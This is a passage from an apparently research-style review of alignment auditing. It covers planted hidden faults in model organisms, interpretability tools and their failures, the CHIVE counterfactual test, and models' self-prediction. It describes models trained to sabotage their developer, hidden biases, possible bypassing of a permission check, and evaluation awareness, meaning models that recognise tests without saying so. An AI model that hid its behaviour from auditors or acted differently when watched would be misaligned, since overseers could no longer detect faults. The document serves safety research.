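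An agent based on GPT-5 that saw this output and could send five prompts to the two models identified at least the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. The best agent without the output did so for 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts. An agent with the output that sent no prompts reached 82%, so the output alone was usually enough to identify the subject. Agents found the details less often. The agent with five prompts earned a grade of 4 or 5 out of 5 on only 30% of organisms, compared with 1% for the best agent without the output.

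Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. When every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by always representing cakes a little, whatever the text. To test this, they took the component of each activation along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's. The trained models got worse at predicting their own training documents, and two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text. Broad training, of the kind that turns a raw model into a chat assistant, left few or no traces. A tool that finds a planted fault through such a trace might therefore find nothing in a commercial model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found a similar concentration in the weights of the AuditBench models, where a single dominant direction of change isolates the planted behaviour.

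As a remedy, Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the training data. When they mixed the two in equal parts, none of their agents reached an average grade above 2. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried the same ratio with other tools and got less consistent results. Across eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing made the fault substantially harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

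Their larger experiment shows how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless faults in two small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods, adjusting each so that the resulting models showed a given fault about equally often. Even so, the easiest model to read was often much easier than the hardest, and the order of the methods changed with the fault and the original model. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so these gaps were not just random variation between training runs.

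Faults were usually harder to find in two kinds of organism. For the first kind, the researchers planted the fault by altering data that the model's developer had used in an ordinary stage of training. Activation oracles identified the fault in 10.8% of attempts on these. Organisms of the second kind were fresh models that learned the fault only by imitating the outputs of a faulty model. Oracles identified the fault in 16.3% of attempts on these, compared with 41.1% on organisms trained directly. The tools seem to find less when the training is more realistic. The strongest results also generally required the original model for comparison, which an auditor of a commercial model often won't have. The models have only about a billion parameters each, though, and a planted fault such as liking Italian food is very different from deception.

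Planting a fault can also distort the comparison with an auditor who has no tool. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes organisms that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when answering "yes" or "no" to questions such as whether to buy a car. Because training had rewarded only that single word, the organisms gave no reasons when asked. An auditor who can only chat does badly on such a model, which makes any interpretability tool look better. After retraining with a gentler method, an organism with the same rule could explain its decisions. The damage from training can also make a tool look worse. The logit lens recovered more about the hidden rule from organisms that had regained more of their general ability in retraining.

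Wang and colleagues then trained their own model organisms, versions of Llama 3.1 8B with a bias in answering medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. They trained only the final answers, not the written reasoning. Across 163 organisms, how often the reasoning openly relied on the bias had a correlation of 0.79 with how well a chat-only agent identified the bias. The agent did well mainly on organisms that revealed the bias in their reasoning, which a model that hides its reasons would not do.

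Some of that correlation may come from differences between the biases, since the racial bias was the easiest to find and the age bias the hardest. How much the tools helped also depended on the bias. SAE features, honesty steering and a lens similar to the logit lens all helped the agent find the racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding the age bias. Retaining more of the original model's abilities had no consistent effect. The lens produced more relevant words for racial bias in organisms with better medical knowledge, but fewer for gender bias in organisms that were better at conversation.

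Averaging an organism's trained weights with the original ones takes little compute and makes the organism more natural by bringing it closer to the original model. For an organism with the age bias, Wang and colleagues could undo a fifth of the change without making the biased answers noticeably rarer. The fault is still planted, however, and Karvonen and colleagues consider it unclear whether uplift measured on such models carries over to behaviour nobody planted.

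### Which steps the agents took

The success rates also depend on how much interpretation the designers did before the agent started. The table divides the work into four steps: choosing where to look, naming what is there, linking the name to a behaviour and reaching a verdict.

| Study | Choosing | Naming | Linking | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | People | People, with tools | People | People |
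| *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | Agent | Tools; the SAE that worked had the planted documents in its training data | Agent | Agent, or a second agent that combined many runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, SAE and oracle set-ups | Designers fixed the 50 prompts and the layer, and filtered the output | Tools | Agent | Agent made ten guesses |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Designers chose the layer, agent chose the conversations | NLA | Agent | Agent |
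| Minder and colleagues | Designers | Agent, from lists of words and steered answers | Agent | Agent |
| Szablewski and colleagues | Designers | Oracles, or a language model reading steered answers | Language model; skipped for the two lenses | Language model; skipped for the two lenses |
| Wang and colleagues | Designers supplied ten biased answers | Tools; the designers had the SAE features relabelled on clinical text | Agent | Agent |

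Designers made many of the choices, sometimes already knowing the answer. Szablewski and colleagues went furthest in their test of the logit lens and its variant, where a judge who already knew the fault scored how many of the words were relevant. That score measures whether the words contain information about the fault, not whether an auditor would recognise it. Wang and colleagues gave their agent ten answers that each showed the bias, whereas an auditor of the booking assistant would first have to find such answers among ten thousand conversations.

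The verdicts are also easier than in a real audit. An agent in AuditBench succeeds if one of its ten guesses is right, so its score measures hypothesis generation. Someone would still have to test the ten guesses and discard nine. Repeated runs raise the same problem. If an agent with an NLA wins 13% of the time and its runs are independent, the chance of at least one win in n runs is

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^n$$

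which is about 75% for ten runs. An agent that wins 3% of the time would reach about 26%. But the auditor would then have ten reports, of which only one or two are likely to be right, and nothing in the game shows her which.

Every target in the table had a planted fault, so an agent that always reports a fault would not be penalized. A test of false alarms needs some healthy models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two in a test of the methods that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent correctly identified the three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag either of the healthy ones. The test covered only five models, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. Because a person took part, the test also doesn't show whether the agent alone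 would have cleared the healthy models.

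## Do the tools help explain behaviour that nobody planted?

An auditor of a commercial model mostly has to explain behaviour that nobody planted, such as a strange mistake or an odd choice. Karvonen and colleagues built a large test of this task in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, which also showed how easily a language model can guess published causes. They judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. For example, if a misleading word in a question caused a wrong answer, replacing that word should correct the answer.

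### Finding causes by editing prompts

Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds odd behaviour and looks for its cause in four stages:

1. It runs the target model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It then writes a yes-or-no question that another model uses to count how often the behaviour occurs.
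3. An agent investigates the cause by running 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how much the rate changes.
4. A judge model reads the record and scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. For the test of interpretability tools, the researchers kept only investigations with an average score of at least 8.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and misstated it in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. With the names "upper" and "lower", it appeared in about 57%.

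The agent also ruled out other causes. Gemma still got the range wrong 93% of the time when it saw the function without the rest of the script, and 73% of the time when a comment explained what each parameter did. Without looking at any activations, the agent found that Gemma relied on the range the names suggested, even though it had worked through the arithmetic correctly.

### Turning experiments into a test

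The agent's explanation may be incomplete or partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues relied only on the measured rates to decide what was true. From each investigation they took up to four claims, each stating that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if the change was at most 15, and they discarded the cases in between.

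The gap makes the labels less sensitive to noise. With 30 responses before the edit and 30 after it, the standard error of the difference is up to 13 points, so an edit with no effect will almost never seem to move the rate by 50 points. However, an edit with a real effect of 30 points could occasionally produce a measured change below 15.

The false claims are hard to spot because they come from edits that the investigating agent thought worth trying, such as removing the rest of the script in the randomNum case. The researchers also dropped claims with a vague mechanism, claims that did not replicate, and edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained, and about half of them were true.

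A second agent, the predictor, then read the original transcript and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the control condition it had nothing else. In the others it could call one tool up to five times:

- An activation oracle answered the predictor's question about a stretch of the transcript that it had chosen.
- An NLA described the activations at up to 32 tokens per call.
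- An SAE returned the 15 strongest features at each of up to 32 tokens, with their labels.

The researchers measured uplift as the change in AUROC. The predictor could not edit the prompt or steer the model, because that would have amounted to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

### No uplift from any tool

The table shows the AUROC on the 1,294 Gemma claims for predictors from three companies.

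| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | NLA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No predictor did better with a tool than without one. Karvonen and colleagues then varied the number of tool calls and tokens per call for Opus 4.8. The change in AUROC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero.

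To get a better result, they rewrote the predictor's instructions by hand and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool. For short transcripts, they gave the predictor the NLA descriptions of every token at once, which removed the risk of choosing the wrong tokens. None of this improved the result. The tools also didn't help on the unfiltered set of claims or on a second target, Qwen3-8B, whether or not Qwen reasoned in writing before it answered.

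Poor labels may explain part of the SAE's failure. The predictor used Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope 2 features, and few of the labels in Meng and colleagues' sample were good. But oracles and NLAs, which don't use labels, did no better.

### The cause and the behaviour without the link

The tools' output almost always described both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the odd behaviour, but it almost never connected the two. For 479 true claims, a judge model searched the NLA descriptions that predictors had requested. It found an explicit statement that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 3 claims (0.6%). When the judge searched the descriptions of every token in the transcripts, the share was still only 1.2%. Of the four steps of interpretation, the tool did the naming, but the predictor still had to do the linking.

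Vaguer hints were common. The judge found at least one description that supported the supposed link for 47% of true claims, but also for 30% of false ones. The frequency of these hints alone predicted which claims were true with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for reading the transcript. Adding the hints to the transcript-based prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

The tools did influence the predictors. After reading NLA output, Opus 4.8 changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than four fifths of those changes were towards predicting that the edit would make no difference. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

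In one example, a user asked Gemma for a small model to run a chatbot, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which cannot write text. The predictor had to estimate the probability that reminding Gemma that a chatbot must reply in natural language would change the recommendation. The NLA descriptions did not mention the difference between models that write text and models that don't, so the predictor concluded that the reminder was unlikely to work and lowered its probability from 50% to 25%. The reminder did not change the recommendation.

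In the other case, Gemma turned the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected" into a script about secret donations to charity. Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" removed the charity from the script. The NLA description at "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, so the predictor again lowered its probability that the edit would matter, from 34% to 20%, but this time it was wrong. In both cases the predictor took the lack of a relevant description as evidence that the prompt element had no effect. An auditor who clears a model because the tool shows nothing suspicious makes the same inference.

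### Why planted faults stand out more

The same three kinds of tool had helped auditors in games with planted faults. Karvonen and colleagues think the difference is in what an auditor has to notice. A planted fault, such as a secret word, often shows up in the tool's output as something that doesn't belong in the conversation, partly because narrow training leaves traces in activations.

The cause of unplanted behaviour is usually in the prompt. The script contains the words "max" and "min", along with everything else that might have misled Gemma. A description that mentions minimum and maximum values is accurate but doesn't stand out, so the auditor still has to work out which part of the prompt caused the behaviour.

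A single activation may also be limited in what it can reveal. It comes from one run of the model, but testing whether an edit would change the answer means comparing two runs. Bazzani and Mossing tested a simpler version of this question. They showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions, each with the correct option marked by a black square, and then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether it had caused the error. A judge then had to use the NLA's description of the activation at the mark to tell which errors the mark had caused.

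Bazzani and Mossing improved the NLA in several ways, such as letting it read many layers at once. Most of their scores rose substantially, including those for recovering secret words, but the score on this question did not. Training beyond the first 100 steps didn't raise it either. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances, in which case the descriptions already contain most of that information.

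### How far the result reaches

The test did not evaluate tools that intervene. Its rules prohibited steering with edited NLA descriptions, which gave some of the best evidence for those descriptions in earlier work. Karvonen and colleagues chose only tools that read activations, and they note that methods that trace a model's weights or circuits might recover the missing link. The link could also be present in the activations, in which case better training or instructions might bring it out.

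The test is also only a stand-in for questions that no edit can settle, and its results may not carry over to them. Karvonen and colleagues point out in their announcement of the study that most of the behaviours in it are simple, such as coding mistakes. Writing code to fool a grader is more sophisticated, and a model may represent it more distinctly. They still regard the failure as a bad sign.

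Samuel Marks, who supervised the study, gave a personal view in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the announcement. Marks called the test fair and counted the result against the tools, but expects interpretability to help most where experiments on inputs and outputs are difficult. One example is a model that refrains from serious harm only because it has detected a test. Checking this with prompt edits would require a scenario that looks real and gives the model a chance to kill someone, which is very hard to build. Another example is an answer with a flaw that the model has detected but that is too subtle for people to notice.

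Marks had still thought the tools could plausibly help here, because the cause isn't always obvious from the transcript. Qwen3-8B, asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. The show's success came up in its written reasoning. Moving the show from the top of the list to the bottom cut the count to 4 of 30, so its position mattered far more than its fame. A tool could have helped by picking out "first in the list" as unusually prominent. Marks thinks the tools may sometimes have done this, but that misleading suggestions and noise cancelled out the benefit.

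Auditors often want to know what a model believed. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this question is harder to separate than it seems from whether an edit would change the model's behaviour. If a tool suggests that a model thought it was allowed to bypass a permission check, this is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought it wasn't allowed. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools' output should count only as "suggestive evidence" for now, and that researchers should say which parts of a finding a reader could have got from the transcript.

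It is also unclear how high a perfect tool could score, since some edits may have effects that nobody can predict without trying them. If the transcript-only predictor was already near that limit, the lack of uplift would be little evidence against the tools. The other half of the study gives some evidence that the predictor was not near the limit.

### Training a model to predict itself

The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model one of its own transcripts, asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour, and trained it to answer yes or no. Qwen3-8B learned from about 37,000 claims, which Claude Opus produced in investigations costing around $26,000 in total. A frontier model could be investigated only by a model of about its own ability, so they also had Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger open model, investigate itself and learn from the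 results.

Both models improved on a type of question that was not in their training. In one version, a user asks who is in the wrong in a story from Reddit and adds an opinion, and the model has to predict whether its verdict would change without the opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted a change. After training, it predicted one in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. Opus 4.8 did worse from the same transcripts (67% and 12%). On multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, the trained Qwen3-8B still attributed its answer to the hint in 53% of the cases where the hint had made no difference.

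On new claims from CHIVE, the trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the transcript. On the unfiltered claims, they did slightly better than Opus, by 0.015 for the small model and 0.033 for the large one. Most of that gain came from claims whose mechanism was vague.

An auditor would get more from a model that could explain its behaviour without anyone first proposing a cause. Karvonen and colleagues tried this too, with weaker results. They asked the models to explain answers that a hint might have influenced, and scored them on whether they named the hint only when it had mattered. Training raised the large model's accuracy from 59% to 68% but didn't help the small one. They also gave the trained models' explanations to other models that had to predict the effects of edits. Weak models predicted better with the explanations, but strong ones did worse, because the explanations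 were confident, specific and often wrong.

### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider can?

A trained model might predict its own behaviour using only general patterns from its training examples, which any other model could learn too, or it might also use information about its internal state that outsiders lack. Researchers call the second ability privileged access. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual test, which trains two models on the same records of the first model's behaviour. If the first model predicts itself better than the second model predicts it, it probably has some access that the second doesn't.

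Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model did on simple questions, such as what the second character of an answer would be. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it. The advantage disappeared when the question was whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway the answer. Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 76.5% of the time.

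Karvonen and colleagues ran this test with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, training each on about 24,000 claims about itself or about the other. Whichever model the claims were about, the other model did as well as that model itself.

However, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) had found a clear advantage with the same pair of models in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. The models had to predict whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change Qwen3-8B's answer, and to what. Qwen got the whole prediction right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. The effect may be fragile, or models may need more training data on varied behaviour to learn the target's general tendencies before any advantage shows.

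The length of the response may also matter. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behaviour by working out its answer internally and then reading off the relevant property. That is feasible when the answer is one letter, but much harder when the behaviour appears somewhere in a long explanation of a script. Their models did fail to predict properties of long responses. This would fit the difference between the two later studies, though not Binder and colleagues' own result on hints.

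Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, report a different sign of self-access. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain which parts of a prompt influenced it, using explanations that were correct for an earlier version of the model. Its behaviour shifted a little during training, so some of those explanations no longer fitted. In those cases, the trained model's explanations matched its new behaviour 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task, although no training example described that behaviour. The effect appeared only when the researchers also trained the model to keep its behaviour close to the original. Changes to activations that shifted the model's answers also tended to shift its explanations in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89.

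The wider evidence is mixed too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites findings that models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations, without being trained to. It also cites a study in which models were no better at guessing their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, than at guessing other models' temperatures.

If the CHIVE result holds for stronger models, an auditor can train a separate model on the same experiments instead of asking the target about itself. She can expect equally good predictions without having to trust the target to be honest.

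## Which checks make an output reliable enough for an audit?

An auditor can rely on a label or description only as far as evidence from outside the tool supports it. Several checks can provide that evidence. Each catches a different error, and some don't need a person. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest as evidence for a single claim. The last row is a fallback for claims that no other check can settle.

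| Check | Error it catches | Is a person needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a random sample of outputs | A tool that is often wrong | Yes, at least to test an automated judge |
| Control false discoveries | Features that match a behaviour by chance | Only to supply labelled examples |
| Change the activations | A feature or description with no influence on the model's output | No, except to interpret odd results |
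| Edit the prompt and resample | The wrong cause in the prompt | No, an agent can do it |
| Inspect the training data | The wrong origin for a behaviour | Someone with access to the data |
| Compare groups that should differ | A measure that does not follow what it is meant to measure | Yes, to choose fair groups |

### Judging a random sample

The simplest check is to draw outputs at random, have a person judge them, and report the share that are right with a margin for luck. Meng and colleagues' 23 good labels out of 200 give 11.5%, but another 200 features would have given a somewhat different figure. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true shares that fit the result:

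$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the share in the sample, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 23 out of 200, the range is about 8% to 17%. If 800 features had given the same share, the range would be 9.5% to 13.9%, so a sample four times as large makes the range about half as wide.

The confidence interval on the error rate matters most when a check finds no errors. Suppose an auditor checks 30 labels and finds no errors. A tool that is wrong 10% of the time would still pass that check about one time in 24, so she can't rule out an error rate of nearly 10%.

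She also has to sample from the outputs that the audit uses. If an agent searches a dictionary for alarming labels, wrong labels may be more common among the results than in the dictionary as a whole, so the 11.5% would not apply to those results.

A person can test an automated judge on a sample and then let it grade the rest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a grader to decide whether NLA descriptions showed that the model thought it was being tested. Two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%, which puts the true rate of agreement between about 94% and 99%. Denamganaï tested a judge on pairs of descriptions with known answers. It judged 97.5% of identical pairs to be the same and every heavily altered pair to be different. Denamganaï needed the judge because another model, asked to falsify one claim in each description, often swapped in a near-synonym,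 such as "advantages" for "benefits". The judge confirmed a change of meaning in only 48% of the edits.

Such tests show that the judge reads a description as a person would. They can't show that the description is right about the model.

Sampling can also only test claims that someone can verify, and developers can now train a tool to get those claims right. Bazzani and Mossing gave an NLA an extra reward in the last 50 steps of its training when a judge model found its claims about the text true, and penalised false ones. Its checkable claims became substantially more accurate. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Adding the reward only at the end probably improves the tool, but it weakens sampling as a check, because the accuracy of the checkable claims becomes a worse guide to the accuracy of claims about the model's reasoning, which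 the judge could not reward.

### Searching thousands of features

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested thousands of small regions without correcting for the number of tests, and some appeared to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake with a copy of BERT whose weights are random. Some of the many components of its activations correlated significantly with whether a film review was positive.

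An auditor who tests 16,384 features for a link to dishonesty, with the usual 5% threshold, should expect about 820 to pass even if none has any link. The standard remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Marin-Llobet and Ferrando use in their feature search. It ranks the features by p-value, the chance that an unrelated feature would look at least as strongly linked. It then keeps the top k, where k is the largest rank that satisfies

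$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

Here m is the number of features tested and q is the share of false discoveries the auditor will accept. To keep 100 of 16,384 features with q at 10%, the hundredth-smallest p-value must be below about 0.0006.

Features in a dictionary often fire together, so one may look linked to a behaviour only because it accompanies another that is. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, from November 2025, deals with this by using Model-X knockoffs, a method that gives every feature a fake partner to compete against. Its test case is the link between SAE features and sentiment in film reviews:

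1. Record how strongly each feature fires on 4,096 sentences labelled positive or negative.
2. Generate a fake copy of each feature, called a knockoff. The knockoffs have the same correlations with each other and with the other features as the real ones do, but the procedure that makes them never sees the sentiment labels.
3. Train a classifier to predict sentiment from the real features and the knockoffs together, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
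4. For each feature, subtract the size of the knockoff's weight from the size of the real feature's weight. Call the difference W.
5. Keep the features whose W is at least τ, where τ is the smallest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -\tau\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge \tau\}} \le q$$

The threshold works because a useless feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features that lose by at least τ therefore estimates how many useless ones win by at least τ. With q at 10%, the method kept 129 of 512 features, so at most 11 can have lost by τ or more.

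The method doesn't require a person to read examples, but it needs more texts than features, so the test covered only the 512 most active of 32,768 features in one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small model. This selection would probably exclude a deception feature that rarely fires. The 10% limit is also approximate, because the knockoffs come from a normal distribution, which only roughly matches features that are zero on most tokens.

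The method limits false discoveries among the features it keeps, but it may have missed real ones, so the paper goes too far in describing the other 383 features as noise or spurious correlations. The result shows only that the kept features carry information about sentiment that the others don't. The labels on the kept features could still be wrong. In an audit, the first step would be the hardest, because someone has to supply texts known to contain deception.

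Correcting for chance does not remove every false discovery. Even in the random BERT, a simple classifier that read the activations predicted sentiment better than guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network, as Heap and colleagues did with label scores, and reporting only what the trained model adds. For such classifiers, this comparison removed some discoveries and made others much weaker.

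An agent also finds more chance matches if it keeps checking its results and stops as soon as they look significant. With five evenly spaced looks at the data, a 5% false-positive rate grows to about 14%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the evaluator looks, and even if the evaluator chooses the next test based on the last result.

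### Switching features off

A feature with a genuine statistical link to a behaviour may still have no effect on it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma 2 9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical method with a correction for false discoveries had picked out 39 features for this kind of question. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, but switching off the 23rd raised it to 0.403.

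They chose that example afterwards as an illustration, but their wider results agree with it. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, they tried to predict whether switching off a feature would make an answer more or less likely. A simple classifier fitted to the features' activity predicted the right direction in only 17% to 35% of cases where there was an effect. The gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to a small change in the activation, predicted it correctly in 91% to 97%. In ordinary text, a feature fires along with everything that usually accompanies it, while an intervention changes the feature alone. Computing a gradient takes one extra pass through the model per prompt, so an auditor could use gradients to screen many features and run real interventions on a shortlist.

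The real interventions need a comparison, since switching off almost any active feature changes something. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) has a good control. Liu and Deng used the model's weights to predict which word each feature promotes, then switched the feature off and measured the change in that word's score. They paired each feature with another from the same layer that fired at the same token with the same strength but promoted no coherent group of words. The tested feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Its median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for its partner.

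This is strong evidence that such features do what the weights predict. It covers only features that promote a recognisable group of words, which are about a quarter of the features in the Gemma 2 models. It would support a claim that a feature promotes the word "trust", but showing that the feature makes the model deceive people would require a test of deceptive behaviour.

An intervention with no effect is weaker evidence than one that changes the output. Networks often have several routes to the same output, so when researchers switch off one component, others can compensate. An auditor who switches off a suspicious feature and sees no change has not shown that the feature was irrelevant.

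### Steering with an edited description

Free-text descriptions have no single feature to switch off, which is why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered with an edited description when they changed the rabbit in the couplet to a mouse. The direction of the push is the difference between what the reconstructor (AR) makes of the edited text and of the original:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{original}})$$

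$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}$$

Here h is the model's real activation at the line break. Dividing Δ by its length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by the length of h scales the result to the activation. With α at 0.5, the added vector is half as long as h, which is a large change.

At that strength and above, Claude Opus 4.6 no longer ended the line with "rabbit", but only about half the attempts succeeded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest three reasons for the failures. The plan may matter most at a layer other than the one the NLA reads, it may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may reproduce it imperfectly.

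There is some evidence that a steering test can fail because the auditor chose the wrong layer. Replacing the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited text did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but the same replacement in Claude Haiku 3.5, an older model, consistently produced "mouse". The Haiku test used an NLA trained on the layer where earlier research had located the plan. A failed steering test is therefore weak evidence that the description is false.

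A success is stronger evidence, but the auditor has to rule out simpler explanations. The word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the steering might have made the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere, whether or not it was planning a rhyme. The experiment with the rewarded even numbers avoids this problem, because changing "reward" to "penalty" added no numbers to the text. The researchers also checked that the model still always answered with a number.

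Even so, the result is fragile, because whether Opus 4.6 gives even numbers at all depends on small details of the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that the experiment does not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface, so an outside auditor with only that access could not have confirmed the result.

The steering test also checks only the part of the description that the researchers edited. The same description of the couplet contained invented lines of verse, and the change from rabbit to mouse does not support them.

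### Why the reconstruction score is not a check

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that users of NLAs still rely mainly on the reconstruction score. But a score that barely changes when a claim is false can't be used to detect false claims.

Denamganaï found that lightly paraphrasing a description changed the score more than making one of its claims false. In one description, the user's domain was trademark compliance. Changing "trademark" to "copyright" made one claim false and left the other eight true. Edits of this kind increased the angle between the rebuilt activation and the real one by 0.06 degrees on average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, and a description of a different conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

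These numbers come from one NLA for a 7-billion-parameter model, but the cause is general because training never requires the reconstructor to distinguish a true description from a nearly identical false one.

### Editing the prompt and reading the data

Checks on the prompt and the training data are stronger because they don't depend on the activations. To test a claim about what in a prompt caused a behaviour, the auditor can edit the prompt and resample, as Karvonen and colleagues do in CHIVE.

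The number of responses an auditor needs depends on how often the behaviour occurs. CHIVE's 30 responses per prompt are enough for behaviour that occurs most of the time. If an assistant gives false refund terms in 2% of conversations, there is a 55% chance that 30 responses will contain no example, and the auditor needs about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Detecting that an edit reduces the rate from 2% to 1% would take thousands of responses.

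An edit can also change more than the auditor intended. Replacing the spy party with a dinosaur party removes the spies, but it may alter the tone or the child's apparent age. The auditor can guard against this by removing the same element in several ways, and by making other edits that keep it but change the text around it. An agent can make these edits, and a person need only read the edited prompts to confirm that they differ as the agent reports.

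The evidence for where a behaviour came from is in the training data, as it was for the Russian replies. But large training datasets contain many odd things, so an auditor who searches long enough may find something that fits almost any theory. She can make the check harder to pass by predicting more than one fact. For example, if malformed examples taught a model to switch to Korean, the data should contain malformed Korean examples and few in languages the model never switches to.

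### When nobody can observe the answer

Edits and data can't settle whether a model believed it was being tested, and counting how often the model mentions it is not enough. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute tests of two Claude models. When asked afterwards whether an interaction had been an evaluation, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for the earlier Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it was being evaluated only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

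The best available check is to compare groups of transcripts in which the belief should be more or less common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three such comparisons with their NLA measure, which counts a transcript as aware if any of 50 sampled descriptions mentions a test:

- **Tests against real use.** The measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, against two of the 50 ordinary coding transcripts (4%). On 7 of those 10, Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test in its own words.
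- **Steering.** They built a vector from the difference between a prompt that tells the model it is being tested and a matched prompt that doesn't. Adding the vector raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- **More realistic rewrites.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

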